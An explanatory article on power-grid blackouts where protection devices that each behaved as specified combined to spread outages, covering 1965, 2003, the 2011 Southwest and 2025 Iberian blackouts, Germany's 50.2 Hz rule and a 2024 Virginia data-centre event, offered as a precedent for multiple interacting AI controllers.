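# Protection system interaction failures on power grids as a precedent for interacting AI controllers

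## What is an interaction failure?

A protection system interaction failure is a power outage or other harm that results from the combined actions of automatic devices on an electricity grid, each of which behaved as its owners had specified. Grids depend on thousands of these devices. Most measure conditions at one spot and act on that measurement alone, often in a fraction of a second. This works nearly every day, but in several large blackouts, including those in the American Southwest in 2011 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, devices that followed their settings helped a disturbance grow.

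### How a grid stays in balance

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into an outage that affected an estimated 50 million people, gives two reasons why grids are hard to run. First, large-scale storage was too expensive, so generators had to produce electricity at the instant customers used it. Batteries have eased this somewhat since 2004, but supply and demand must still match from moment to moment. Second, operators can't choose the path alternating current takes through a network without control devices that are too expensive for general use. Power flows over every available path, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). When a line opens, its share moves to the remaining paths at once, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

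A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. In North America the current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), and the large generators on a grid turn in step with it. They speed up and the frequency rises when generation exceeds demand, and both fall when generation is too low. Large swings in frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades.

Voltage is more local and depends heavily on reactive power, the part of electrical power that does no net work but raises or lowers local voltage. Generators and capacitors supply reactive power, while motors, transformers and heavily loaded lines consume it. Reactive power travels only short distances over busy lines, so a distant power station cannot make up a shortage in a city. Voltage can collapse if it falls too low, and excessive voltage can make current arc across insulation.

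Control-room staff manage this mainly by preparing in advance. Under the "N-1" rule, they must run the grid so that it would survive the loss of its most important single line or generator. After such a loss, they have up to 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next one. They cannot control what happens in the first seconds. Instability can develop within a few cycles, each a sixtieth of a second long, and at the height of the 2003 blackout, thousands of events occurred on the grid in under three minutes.

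Even several minutes may be too little time for an operator to prevent a collapse. On November 9, 1965, a blackout spread from the Niagara River over most of the northeastern United States. Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, lost its system about twelve minutes after the first disturbance (Federal Power Commission, 1965). Its operator had full authority to disconnect customers or cut ties to neighbouring utilities, but had no standing instruction on the grid frequency at which to do either. The operator eventually tried and failed to cut the main drain on the system. The Commission thought that disconnecting some areas promptly might have saved the rest of the city.

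### The devices that act first

A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency. When a set limit is crossed, it triggers a circuit breaker, a heavy switch that opens the line and disconnects equipment. A device's setting is the threshold, delay or gain that determines when and how strongly it acts (gain is the size of the response to a given change). Lines normally have a primary relay, which reacts to a short circuit almost immediately, and backup relays in case the primary one fails. A backup relay also covers equipment further away and waits longer, so that devices closer to the fault can act first. *Controlling Cascading Failures with Cooperative Autonomous Agents*, a qualifying paper at Carnegie Mellon University (Hines, 2005), gives a delay of one to two seconds for one common type, the "zone 3" relay.

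While relays protect particular pieces of equipment, a remedial action scheme (RAS), also called a special protection scheme, is meant to protect a wider area. It automatically reconfigures the grid when predefined conditions occur, for example by tripping generators. Engineers usually study the network beforehand to find the events that would strain it, and set a response to each. In 1965, a power station on the St. Lawrence River had an arrangement like this. When two lines out of the station opened, 5 of its 16 generators disconnected automatically, and the others kept supplying nearby factories. The Federal Power Commission judged that with all 16 running, a surge would probably have blacked out the surrounding area.

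Such a scheme depends on how well its trigger matches the event it was designed for. In 2003 a scheme in New Brunswick, designed for the loss of a particular line to New England, disconnected 380 megawatts (MW) of generation while that line was still in service. A power surge from the blackout, together with a rise in frequency, had triggered the scheme.

Automatic load shedding is cruder. When frequency or voltage falls below a threshold, relays disconnect blocks of customers to bring demand back towards supply and protect the rest of the system. Around Cleveland in 2003, load shedding cut off about 1,750 MW, but the frequency kept falling.

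Inverters, the power electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid, are a more recent addition. A conventional generator has a heavy rotor whose momentum slows any change in frequency. With an inverter, software largely determines how output responds to a change in voltage or frequency, and whether the equipment stays connected through a brief disturbance, which engineers call ride-through. A fast response can be an advantage. Batteries respond quickly and hold frequency closer to 60 hertz, according to the *SOR 2025 Infographic* (2025) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards. Inverters are also becoming more common. Solar, wind and battery capacity all expanded rapidly in 2025, the American Public Power Association (2026) reported from NERC's latest annual review.

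### Misoperation, hidden failure and interaction failure

A misoperation is a protection device acting when it should not, or failing to act when it should. For example, in 1956 a fault struck one of the lines running north from the Beck hydroelectric plant in the Niagara region of Ontario, and the line's circuit breaker failed to open. The plant lost all its generation, and power failed in Ontario and northwestern New York.

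Misoperations are common enough for regulators to keep statistics on them. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by total protection system operations. For western North America, WECC's *Indicator Dashbard Report Q4 2025* gives 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Unnecessary trips are by far the largest reported category, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*.

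A hidden failure is a defect in a protection device that stays unnoticed until another disturbance exposes it. Suppose a relay can detect faults on its own line and on the next one along, but does not trip if a transmitter at the far end signals that the fault is elsewhere. If the transmitter fails, nothing happens for months because no fault occurs that would require the signal. Then lightning strikes the neighbouring line, no signal arrives, and the relay disconnects a healthy line when the grid most needs it. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* calls the part of the grid where a disturbance would activate such a defect the defect's "region of vulnerability". Here that region is the stretch of neighbouring line within the relay's reach.

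Besides broken parts, *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States* (2021) lists bad electrical connections, incorrect settings, inappropriate design and operator error as sources of hidden failures. Incorrect settings matter most here, because a relay with an unsuitable setting may be in perfect working order.

An interaction failure is harm produced by the combined actions of devices or agents that each behaved as specified. To distinguish it from a misoperation or a hidden failure, one can check whether each device would have acted at its setting on the day of the event, and whether that setting still suited the equipment it guarded. If any device fails either check, a misoperation or a hidden failure contributed to the event. If they all pass, the cause must lie in how their actions combined.

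### Three parallel lines

In a hypothetical example, three identical parallel lines each carry 250 MW from a power station to a city, for a total of 750 MW. Each line has a relay that opens it at 350 MW, a limit engineers chose to keep the conductors from overheating. A storm brings down one line. The city still draws 750 MW, so the other two lines now carry 375 MW each. Their relays correctly open both lines to protect them, and the city loses all 750 MW.

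An inspector bench-testing the relays the next morning would find nothing to repair, yet the outage was far larger than necessary. Two lines could have carried almost 700 MW together without tripping, so disconnecting slightly more than 50 MW of demand in time would have kept the rest of the city supplied. Neither relay received measurements from the other line or had a setting based on the lines' combined load.

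The margin is easy to misjudge for the same reason. If n identical lines each carry a flow f and one is lost, each remaining line carries n × f / (n − 1). The remaining lines stay in service only if that flow is below the relay setting s, so f must be below s × (n − 1) / n. For three lines and a setting of 350 MW, the limit is about 233 MW. At 250 MW, each line is 100 MW below its own relay setting, but losing one would raise the flow on the other two to 375 MW and trip them both.

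Real lines seldom share power this evenly, and real relays often wait before acting on an overload. The example also breaks the N-1 rule, so a grid engineer could fairly blame whoever loaded the lines to 250 MW. The term "interaction failure" describes the devices and does not excuse the people who planned or ran the system. But N-1 applies to the whole group of lines, so nobody could check it by testing a relay.

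Hines explains why devices that work properly end up in this position. Grid operators want to keep customers supplied and protect equipment. When lightning strikes a line, a relay serves both aims by briefly disconnecting the line and then restoring it. In a cascade the aims conflict, and the relay is designed to protect the equipment.

Misoperation statistics would not reveal the problem either. The two relays that blacked out the city operated correctly, so they would count as two more operations with no misoperations, slightly lowering the published misoperation rate.

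### Mixed cases

Real events are rarely this pure, but the 1965 blackout resembles the three-line example more closely than most. It began with an attempt to prevent a repeat of 1956. In January 1963 the Ontario utility modified the backup relays on its five lines north from Beck to broaden their protection. The relays then tripped at about 375 MW. The lines could carry considerably more, but the relays needed a low threshold to detect distant faults. At the time the lines carried much less than 375 MW.

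By November 1965 demand had grown, outages at a new steam plant had increased Ontario's imports from the United States, and the average flow on one of the lines had reached 356 MW. The system's operators did not know at what flow the relays would trip. At 5:16 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the relay's setting, and the relay opened the line. The power shifted to the other four lines and pushed each past its own setting, and all four opened in about two and a half seconds. The Federal Power Commission put the flow to the Toronto area at roughly 1,500 MW. By the formula above, five evenly loaded lines with a 375 MW setting can survive the loss of one only if they carry less than 1,500 MW in total, so by this rough estimate there was no margin left.

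Every relay operated as it was set to, but the setting no longer suited the lines, and Hines calls it faulty. The setting is also close to a hidden failure, except that it was exposed by rising demand rather than by a separate disturbance. The 1965 blackout therefore does not meet the second half of the test, although the trouble spread from line to line exactly as in the invented example.

A later stage of the same blackout is closer to a pure interaction failure. The break-up of the network left the American side of the Niagara area with far too much generation, and the frequency rose. Automatic governors shut down the steam plants there, because overspeed can wreck turbine blades. Less than a minute and a half later, the generators at Beck also began tripping. Their control gates had used up their hydraulic oil responding to violent swings in load, and relays shut the units down on low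 oil pressure. Each shutdown made sense for its own plant, but together they turned the area's large power surplus into a shortage, and the frequency began to fall.

The 2003 blackout was even more mixed. It started in Ohio when power lines touched untrimmed trees, and the local utility's computers also failed that afternoon. Backup relays then opened heavily loaded lines that might otherwise have held for 20 or 30 minutes; one line elsewhere in the area lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that these relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread. Once Cleveland was cut off from the rest of the grid and failing for lack of power, the nearby Perry nuclear plant tripped on low frequency, as designed, which removed another 1,223 MW of supply. In a case like this, it makes more sense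 to apply the test to each stage than to label the whole event.

### From relays to AI

The pattern of the three lines may also threaten newer kinds of automatic device when people deploy many of them together. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation, not from written rules. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, acts through tools and responds to the results. Hines's software agents, one at each junction of a simulated grid, used explicit models and optimisation to remove overloads before relays could act, and they did much better when they cooperated. They were neither learned controllers nor AI agents, but his description of the underlying difficulty is general enough to cover both: an agent with incomplete information can at best make "locally correct decisions, which can be globally wrong". A developer can test a learned controller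 or an AI agent alone, much as an engineer tests a relay, but it is a separate question whether certifying components one at a time can establish that the whole is safe.

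## How did automatic actions combine in the blackouts of 2011 and 2025?

The relays that began the 1965 blackout all belonged to one utility. In the American Southwest in 2011, the devices that spread the outage belonged to six organisations in two countries, and in Spain in 2025 they belonged to many separate power plants. Official inquiries reconstructed both later blackouts almost second by second, in enough detail to compare most of the automatic actions with what the devices' owners, or the rules, required.

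### The Southwest, September 8, 2011

On a hot weekday afternoon in 2011, about 2.7 million customers lost power in Arizona, Southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California. (A customer is usually one meter, so more people were affected.) A joint investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC counted more than 100 notable events in under 11 minutes (FERC and NERC, 2012).

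San Diego was importing much of its power that day along two routes. One was the Hassayampa–North Gila line, a 500-kilovolt (kV) line from Arizona. The other, Path 44, was a group of five 230 kV lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. Smaller networks lay between the two, including one run by the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in the desert east of San Diego. The district's 161 and 92 kV lines formed a parallel path, so part of any power displaced from the 500 kV line would flow through them.

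The utility Southern California Edison had installed a separation scheme at San Onofre. If the total current on Path 44 stayed above 8,000 amps, the scheme would open all five lines and cut San Diego off from the north. The table shows that current through the afternoon.

| Time | Automatic action | Current on Path 44 afterwards (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500 kV line from Arizona trips | 5,900 |
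| 15:27:49 | A gas turbine in Baja California trips | 6,200 |
| 15:28:16 | Two Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | The Ramon transformer trips, then lines, generators and 444 MW of demand | about 7,200, after a peak of 7,800 |
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers at Gila trip | 7,400 |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant near Yuma, Arizona trip | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | The El Centro–Pilot Knob line trips | 8,400 |
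| 15:37:58 | The S Line RAS trips 432 MW of generation | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line RAS opens the S Line | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre separation scheme opens Path 44 | none |

The first trip was ordinary. An arc at a switch in the North Gila substation caused a short circuit, and relays opened the line in 43 milliseconds. The line had been carrying 1,391 MW, just over three-quarters of its limit, and had tripped that July without causing a cascade. Most of the power moved to Path 44, and about 23% to the smaller networks in between.

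That was enough to load two of the Imperial Irrigation District's transformers, at Coachella Valley, to 130% of their normal rating. Their relays were set to trip at about 127%, after a delay that shortens as the overload grows, and both transformers tripped within 40 seconds. The district had chosen a low setting because the transformers were rare and expensive. NERC's standard for the main grid required a setting of at least 150%, which the overload would not have reached, but it did not cover these transformers because one side of each operated below 100 kV.

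In its plan for the day, the district had predicted that losing both transformers would overload a third, at Ramon, and then the S Line, its 230 kV connection to San Diego. It planned to respond by starting gas turbines, which take about ten minutes to reach full output. The Ramon transformer stayed in service for just under four minutes, and only that long because its relay was mistakenly set to 207% of the normal rating instead of the 120% the district had intended.

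Meanwhile the California Independent System Operator, which ran the grid for San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, could see that Path 44 was above its 2,500 MW limit. Its staff believed they had the customary 30 minutes to correct this, and they called on a generator that needed 20 minutes to start. The separation scheme did not allow for that 30-minute period, and nobody was monitoring its 8,000-amp threshold. San Diego Gas & Electric later estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of demand in roughly two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to.

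At 15:37:55 a backup relay opened the El Centro–Pilot Knob line, and the southern part of the district could then draw power only through San Diego's grid and the S Line. The current on Path 44 rose above 8,000 amps. The S Line had a remedial action scheme to protect a transformer at the district's end. When the flow towards the district exceeded 269 MW, the scheme reduced it by tripping generators connected near San Diego's end. It did this three seconds after the El Centro–Pilot Knob line opened. San Diego was relying on the same generators, so it drew replacement power over Path 44, and the current there rose by about 1,100 amps. Four seconds later the scheme opened the S Line itself. The current fell, but not enough to prevent the separation scheme from operating 19 seconds later, for the first time since its installation.

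San Diego, Baja California and the Yuma area now formed an electrical island with far too little generation. Load shedding disconnected 3,080 MW of San Diego's demand in about two seconds. It also disconnected 512 MW in Baja California, but about 590 MW of generation tripped there at almost the same moment, which more than offset the reduction in demand. The frequency briefly levelled off near 57.2 hertz. Three units at a San Diego power plant, producing a total of 520 MW, were set to trip at 57.3 hertz and did so. The frequency then fell below 57 hertz, where most of the remaining generators were set to trip. The whole island had lost power 17 seconds after the separation.

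San Diego's utility lost 4,293 MW of demand and about 1.4 million customers. Baja California lost 2,150 MW and 1.1 million customers, and the Imperial Irrigation District lost 929 MW and 146,000 customers.

### Schemes that nobody had studied together

Staff at FERC and NERC built a computer model of the western grid, matched it to recordings from the day, and reran the event with some of the actions changed. In one run, the S Line RAS opened the S Line without disconnecting the generators. The current on Path 44 settled at about 7,730 amps, the separation scheme did not operate, and only the Imperial Irrigation District lost power. When the RAS took no action at all, the current stayed above 8,000 amps and the separation scheme still operated. So the RAS could have prevented the blackout in San Diego if it had skipped its first step, disconnecting the generators, and only opened the line.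 Its designers had put the generators first because they wanted to relieve the S Line, and either step would do that.

When the staff simulated the afternoon without the separation scheme, San Diego kept its power, with minor overloads around San Onofre. They also simulated the scheme operating by accident on a normal day and found that San Diego and Baja California could black out whenever San Diego's demand exceeded 3,500 MW. In 2010 demand was that high for 851 hours, about a tenth of the year. The model tracked the real event closely up to the separation, but the regional grid models could not reproduce the collapse that followed, so these results deserve some caution.

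No owner or operator had run such a simulation before the blackout. Southern California Edison had classified its scheme as a "Safety Net", a last defence against unlikely and extreme events, and believed that Safety Nets did not require study. Until October 2011, WECC, the regional reliability body, excluded both Safety Nets and local schemes such as the S Line RAS from its definition of a remedial action scheme, so neither scheme received WECC's periodic reviews.

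A review of the S Line scheme might have led the district to retire it. The district had installed it partly to protect the only transformer of its kind at the El Centro substation, but had since added another. Changes at a substation near San Diego had addressed the other reason for the scheme. The district supplied the settings, and San Diego Gas & Electric checked them against its own protection. FERC and NERC found no sign that anyone had compared the settings with the overload relay on the transformer that the scheme protected.

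### Which devices met their specification in 2011?

Most of the automatic systems in the 2011 blackout worked as intended. The relays on the 500 kV line isolated a real fault almost instantly, and load shedding disconnected customers at the frequencies its owners had chosen. The Coachella Valley relays, the S Line remedial action scheme (RAS) and the separation scheme all acted at their settings, and FERC and NERC said the RAS had "operated as designed".

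The inquiry found two clear departures from specification. A bad fuse connection in Baja California stopped a relay from opening its end of a line when the frequency fell, but the relay at the other end opened the line less than a second later, so the fault made little difference. The Ramon relay was set incorrectly, which delayed the blackout. With the intended setting, the transformer would have tripped about four minutes earlier, almost immediately after the two at Coachella Valley. After the event the district corrected the relay to 120%. FERC and NERC judged that the correction had increased the risk of another cascade, because operators would have less time to respond.

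The damage came mainly from devices whose specifications did not suit the system. The S Line RAS is the clearest example. When it operated, the transformer it protected was carrying 38% of its normal rating, and the transformer's own relay would not have tripped it below 178%. The scheme used flow on the S Line to estimate the transformer's load, but that flow no longer reflected the load. Like the Beck relays in 1965, the scheme had a setting that no longer suited the equipment it protected, so this was not a pure interaction failure.

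The Coachella Valley relays were set to protect transformers that were hard to replace, and the transformers survived. But the region needed them to carry an overload long enough for somebody to start a generator. Similarly, an owner can reasonably protect a turbine from low frequency, but the San Diego units that tripped at 57.3 hertz did so a tenth of a hertz above the level at which the island's frequency had begun to steady. San Onofre's two reactors were on the side of the separation that kept its power, but the jolt briefly accelerated their turbines and the control logic shut both down. FERC and NERC thought these controls too sensitive for a grid in which relays need a moment to clear a fault. By chance, losing the reactors helped the rest of the western grid, which suddenly had 3,400 MW more generation than demand.

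FERC and NERC traced the blackout mainly to weak planning and to operators' poor view of conditions outside their own areas, rather than to interactions between devices, and concluded that the grid had not met the N-1 rule that afternoon. The two explanations are compatible. Operators believed they were meeting the rule because the limits for the 500 kV line and Path 44 did not account for the relays and schemes that would act once the line was lost. The district's study for the day also assumed that more than 600 MW of generation in Mexico was running, when it was down for maintenance, so it did not show that losing the line would trip the Coachella Valley transformers.

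### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people were affected. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Full restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 hours in Portugal.

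ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years and the first in which excessive voltage drove the cascade.

The trouble began in the half hour before the collapse, when operators in Spain and France responded to two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid. They damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting transmission lines, but both measures also raise voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) attributes this to reactive power, which raises voltage when there is a surplus. A high-voltage line supplies reactive power whenever it is energised and consumes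 it in proportion to the square of the current, so a lightly loaded line supplies more than it consumes. Reducing exports lowered the currents, and reconnecting lines added new sources of reactive power.

Control-room staff in Spain usually corrected high voltage by manually connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. They had disconnected some of these reactors when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in service. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note by an American non-profit research institute, counts more than one hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning.

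From 12:32:00 the voltage began to rise quickly. Over the next 48 seconds, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required these plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to the active power they produced, whatever the local voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, that ratio is about 0.2 (tan(arccos 0.98)). Albustami and Taha calculate that a 500 MW reduction at that power factor would reduce absorption by roughly 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) while the voltage was already climbing. Smaller wind and solar units cut or lost a further 208 MW. Net demand on the local distribution grids rose by about 317 MW, apparently in part because rooftop solar systems were disconnecting on high voltage.

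### The overvoltage loop

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage protection and disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar generation. These plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so the voltage rose again when they disconnected. At 12:33:16, 727 MW tripped in the province of Badajoz. A second later another 928 MW began to trip across Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres. Spain lost 2,010 MW in three steps within about 20 seconds. Each step removed some absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

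An invented example shows how such a loop continues. Suppose four plants are connected to a grid at 433 kV, and their relays are set to trip at 436, 438, 442 and 446 kV. When one plant trips, the grid loses the reactive power absorption it provided, and the voltage at the others rises by 4 kV. A small disturbance raises the voltage by 3 kV, to 436, and the first plant trips. The voltage rises to 440 kV, which trips the second plant, then to 444, which trips the third, and then to 448, which trips the fourth. If each loss raised the voltage by only 1 kV, the cascade would stop after one plant, at 437 kV. The loop continues as long as each trip raises the voltage enough to reach the next relay's setting. As with the three parallel lines, a device that disconnects to protect its own equipment increases the stress on the equipment still connected.

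In Spain, the highest permitted grid voltage was close to the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. When one plant tripped, a rise of a few kilovolts could therefore be enough to trip its neighbours.

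Operators also lacked a direct view of the voltages that triggered protection. Albustami and Taha note that just before the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European range. Standard security tools, they point out, check the voltage on the transmission grid, not at relays further down. According to EPRI, fast voltage changes on the 400 kV side of the substations that collect renewable power caused overvoltage on the 220 kV side, and protection then disconnected the substations. The European scale for classifying incidents also excludes short voltage violations. A violation must last more than 30 seconds to count, and Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to the extract from the panel's report in a Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

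### Why load shedding could not help

Losing so much generation also made the frequency fall, and from 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic schemes disconnected pumps and then blocks of customers. Load shedding had at least tended to help in 2011, but in 2025 it countered the falling frequency while worsening the high voltage. When customers are disconnected, their motors and transformers stop absorbing reactive power. The lines also carry less current, so they consume less reactive power while supplying as much as before. EPRI notes that frequency-based load shedding can make an overvoltage worse. Some of the disconnected districts may also have contained rooftop solar panels, in which case the grid lost generation along with demand.

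The lines to France and Morocco had opened by 12:33:21. An underground direct-current link to France kept transferring a fixed amount of power until 12:33:24, and by then the collapse was complete.

According to Albustami and Taha, the panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and that only equipment able to adjust reactive power automatically, such as generators in voltage-control mode and some electronic converters, could have limited the voltage rise. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade. More rotating mass, which many people proposed after the blackout, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) sizes the reserve needed to stop such a cascade by location and response time, because a reactor that takes minutes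 to connect cannot help when relays act within seconds.

### Which devices met their specification in 2025?

Fewer automatic systems met their requirements in the 2025 blackout than in 2011. The clearest compliance was in the defence plans, where the panel found that the load-shedding schemes in Spain and Portugal had performed as required, according to Power Magazine. The requirements were written on the assumption that a large disturbance would involve a shortage of generation and a falling frequency, and the panel recommended that operators revise them to cover fast changes in voltage.

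Large renewable plants running at a fixed power factor were also following the rules, but the rule was a poor fit for the grid. It made each plant's reactive power predictable, which may have been convenient when such plants were few. With many of them on the grid, any rapid cut in their output caused a rapid rise in voltage, and the rule did not require them to counteract it. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* recounts a press briefing at which ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The distinction is fair, since inverters can control voltage if their owners configure them to.

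Other equipment did not do what the rules required. Some generators disconnected too early because their overvoltage thresholds were below the prescribed level, and some tripped instantly where a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. According to ENTSO-E, "many protection settings" either diverged from the requirements or were not aligned with the system's needs. Several large conventional generators also failed to match their reactive output to a reference value at least 75% of the time, as Spanish rules required, although ENTSO-E says some may have been exempt. Even full compliance would have guaranteed little in a fast event, because the rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond.

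So only some of the devices in 2025 were individually correct, and it is hard to say how many. When the panel first reported in October 2025, Spanish network and generating companies had still not supplied some of the data it needed, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The cause of some of the early losses among small wind and solar units remains unknown. The recorded voltages do allow a rough division between faulty and correct trips. An immediate trip at a permitted voltage points to a bad setting or a badly designed local network behind the connection point. But on a 400 kV grid, no generator had to stay connected above 440 kV, or 10% above nominal. Above that voltage, a plant with compliant settings could also disconnect, and losing it would have raised the voltage just as much. Faulty settings probably made the cascade start sooner and progress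 faster. Correcting them all would have widened the margin but left the loop between rising voltage and disconnections in place.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the association's summary of the investigation, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors rather than a single cause. That has left room for Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, and the companies that own the power plants to dispute who was at fault. An official Spanish inquiry blamed both sides in June 2025, citing errors at conventional plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. The ENTSO-E panel's findings on reactive output and protection settings help Red Eléctrica's case. EPRI's review, which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, helps the plant owners' case. It found that fewer voltage-controlling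 units were scheduled that day than on any other recorded day in 2025, and that one unit declared unavailable the night before was not replaced. EPRI gives no opinion on liability, and the ENTSO-E panel, whose members included an expert from Red Eléctrica, left that question to the competent authorities.

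## How else can devices that pass their own tests fail together?

The blackouts of 2011 and 2025 both spread in steps, from one trip to the next. Automatic devices can also fail together without such a chain. In a common-mode response, many devices act at the same moment because they follow the same rule. In unstable feedback, several controllers keep correcting the same quantity, and the combined correction is so large that the error grows. Either can happen even if every device would pass a test on its own, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

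### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

Germany once required a common-mode response from small generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar systems. They all had to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz (Hz), according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a presentation by the German body that writes grid-connection rules. European grids run at 50 Hz, and a higher frequency is a sign of surplus generation, so disconnecting these generators did no harm, and even helped, while there were few of them. But generous subsidies then made solar capacity grow very quickly, and FNN warned that a large disturbance could remove much of the country's solar output at once.

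Suppose solar systems producing 9,000 MW all follow the rule, and a fault elsewhere leaves the grid with 2,000 MW more generation than demand. The frequency climbs to 50.2 Hz and all 9,000 MW disconnect at once, turning the 2,000 MW surplus into a 7,000 MW shortage. The reserve on the European grid could cover a loss of up to 3,000 MW, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi). A power failure would therefore be a real possibility.

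If the same systems instead had thresholds spread evenly across the 1.3 Hz between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz, each tenth of a hertz would cover 9,000 × 0.1 / 1.3, or about 690 MW. A rise to 50.3 Hz would disconnect that much and leave the rest running. If nothing else on the grid responded, the disconnections would remove the whole 2,000 MW surplus by about 50.49 Hz, and the frequency would stop rising there. This fleet differs from the first only in its settings, and each setting is as simple as before.

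A laboratory could test every inverter in the first fleet without finding the danger, because the danger depends on how many megawatts share a threshold. Each inverter would pass by disconnecting at 50.2 Hz. One that ignored the limit would fail, even though it would make the grid slightly safer on a day like the one in the example. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, a case study by DNV, a company that certifies power equipment, uses the episode to argue for testing systems as well as components. DNV sells such tests, but the example supports the argument.

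Germany changed the rule for new systems in 2011, before the old rule had caused a blackout. The engineer Bernd Engel told Clean Energy Wire, a news service on Germany's energy transition, that modern inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. This behaviour has been compulsory across Europe since 2018 and has helped to steady the grid in some real disturbances.

The systems already on people's roofs were harder to deal with. About 400,000 solar plants needed a retrofit, according to the trade publication NS Energy. The *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012), an ordinance that came into force on July 26, 2012, required distribution grid operators to carry out the retrofits and the plants' owners to cooperate. The grid operators financed the work. How urgent such a retrofit is depends partly on the rest of the grid. *Mitigation Measures for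 Photovoltaics Retrofit*, an IEEE paper that simulated the continental European grid, examined how inertia and load affect the frequency after a mass disconnection.

The studies also found that many wind, biomass, small hydroelectric and combined heat and power plants were set to disconnect when the frequency fell below 49.5 Hz. This is arguably worse than disconnecting at 50.2 Hz, which at least moves the frequency in the right direction, though much too far. At 49.5 Hz there is already too little generation, and every plant that disconnects worsens the shortage, as three units in San Diego did in 2011.

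### The Virginia data centres, July 10, 2024

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, reconstructs an event in which data centres in northern Virginia took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid within a minute and a half. The owners had chosen the disconnection settings themselves, for good reasons, and no regulator had told them when to disconnect.

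A data centre has uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which take over when the grid voltage dips. Most use batteries that last long enough to cover a short disturbance or the time a backup generator needs to start. A building with a battery UPS normally returns to grid power soon after the voltage recovers. Another type of UPS uses a heavy flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff typically have to switch the building back to grid power by hand.

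Some data centres also had logic that counted voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within one minute, it moved the building to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it manually. This makes sense for the owner, because repeated dips suggest that the grid supply is unreliable, and running on a generator is better than relying on a battery that keeps switching in and out.

Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so utilities use equipment that automatically closes a line again after a relay opens it, in case the fault has cleared. On July 10 a failed lightning arrestor caused a permanent fault on a 230 kV line, so each attempt to restore the line caused another short circuit and another voltage dip. The equipment made three attempts, mostly staggered between the two ends of the line.

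| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends of the line reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 | One end recloses |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end recloses |

Each fault cut the voltage to between 25 and 40% of normal, but relays cleared every one within 66 milliseconds. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. Utility equipment caused none of this loss. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators switched off capacitors to lower a local voltage that had reached 107% of normal.

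The mismatch in timing was small. If the delay before each later round of attempts had been more than a minute, no minute would have contained three dips. A counter with a 15-second window would not have reached three either, because the first three dips took 15.9 seconds. The utility could have made the first change and the data centres the second, but neither had a reason to unless it knew the other's settings.

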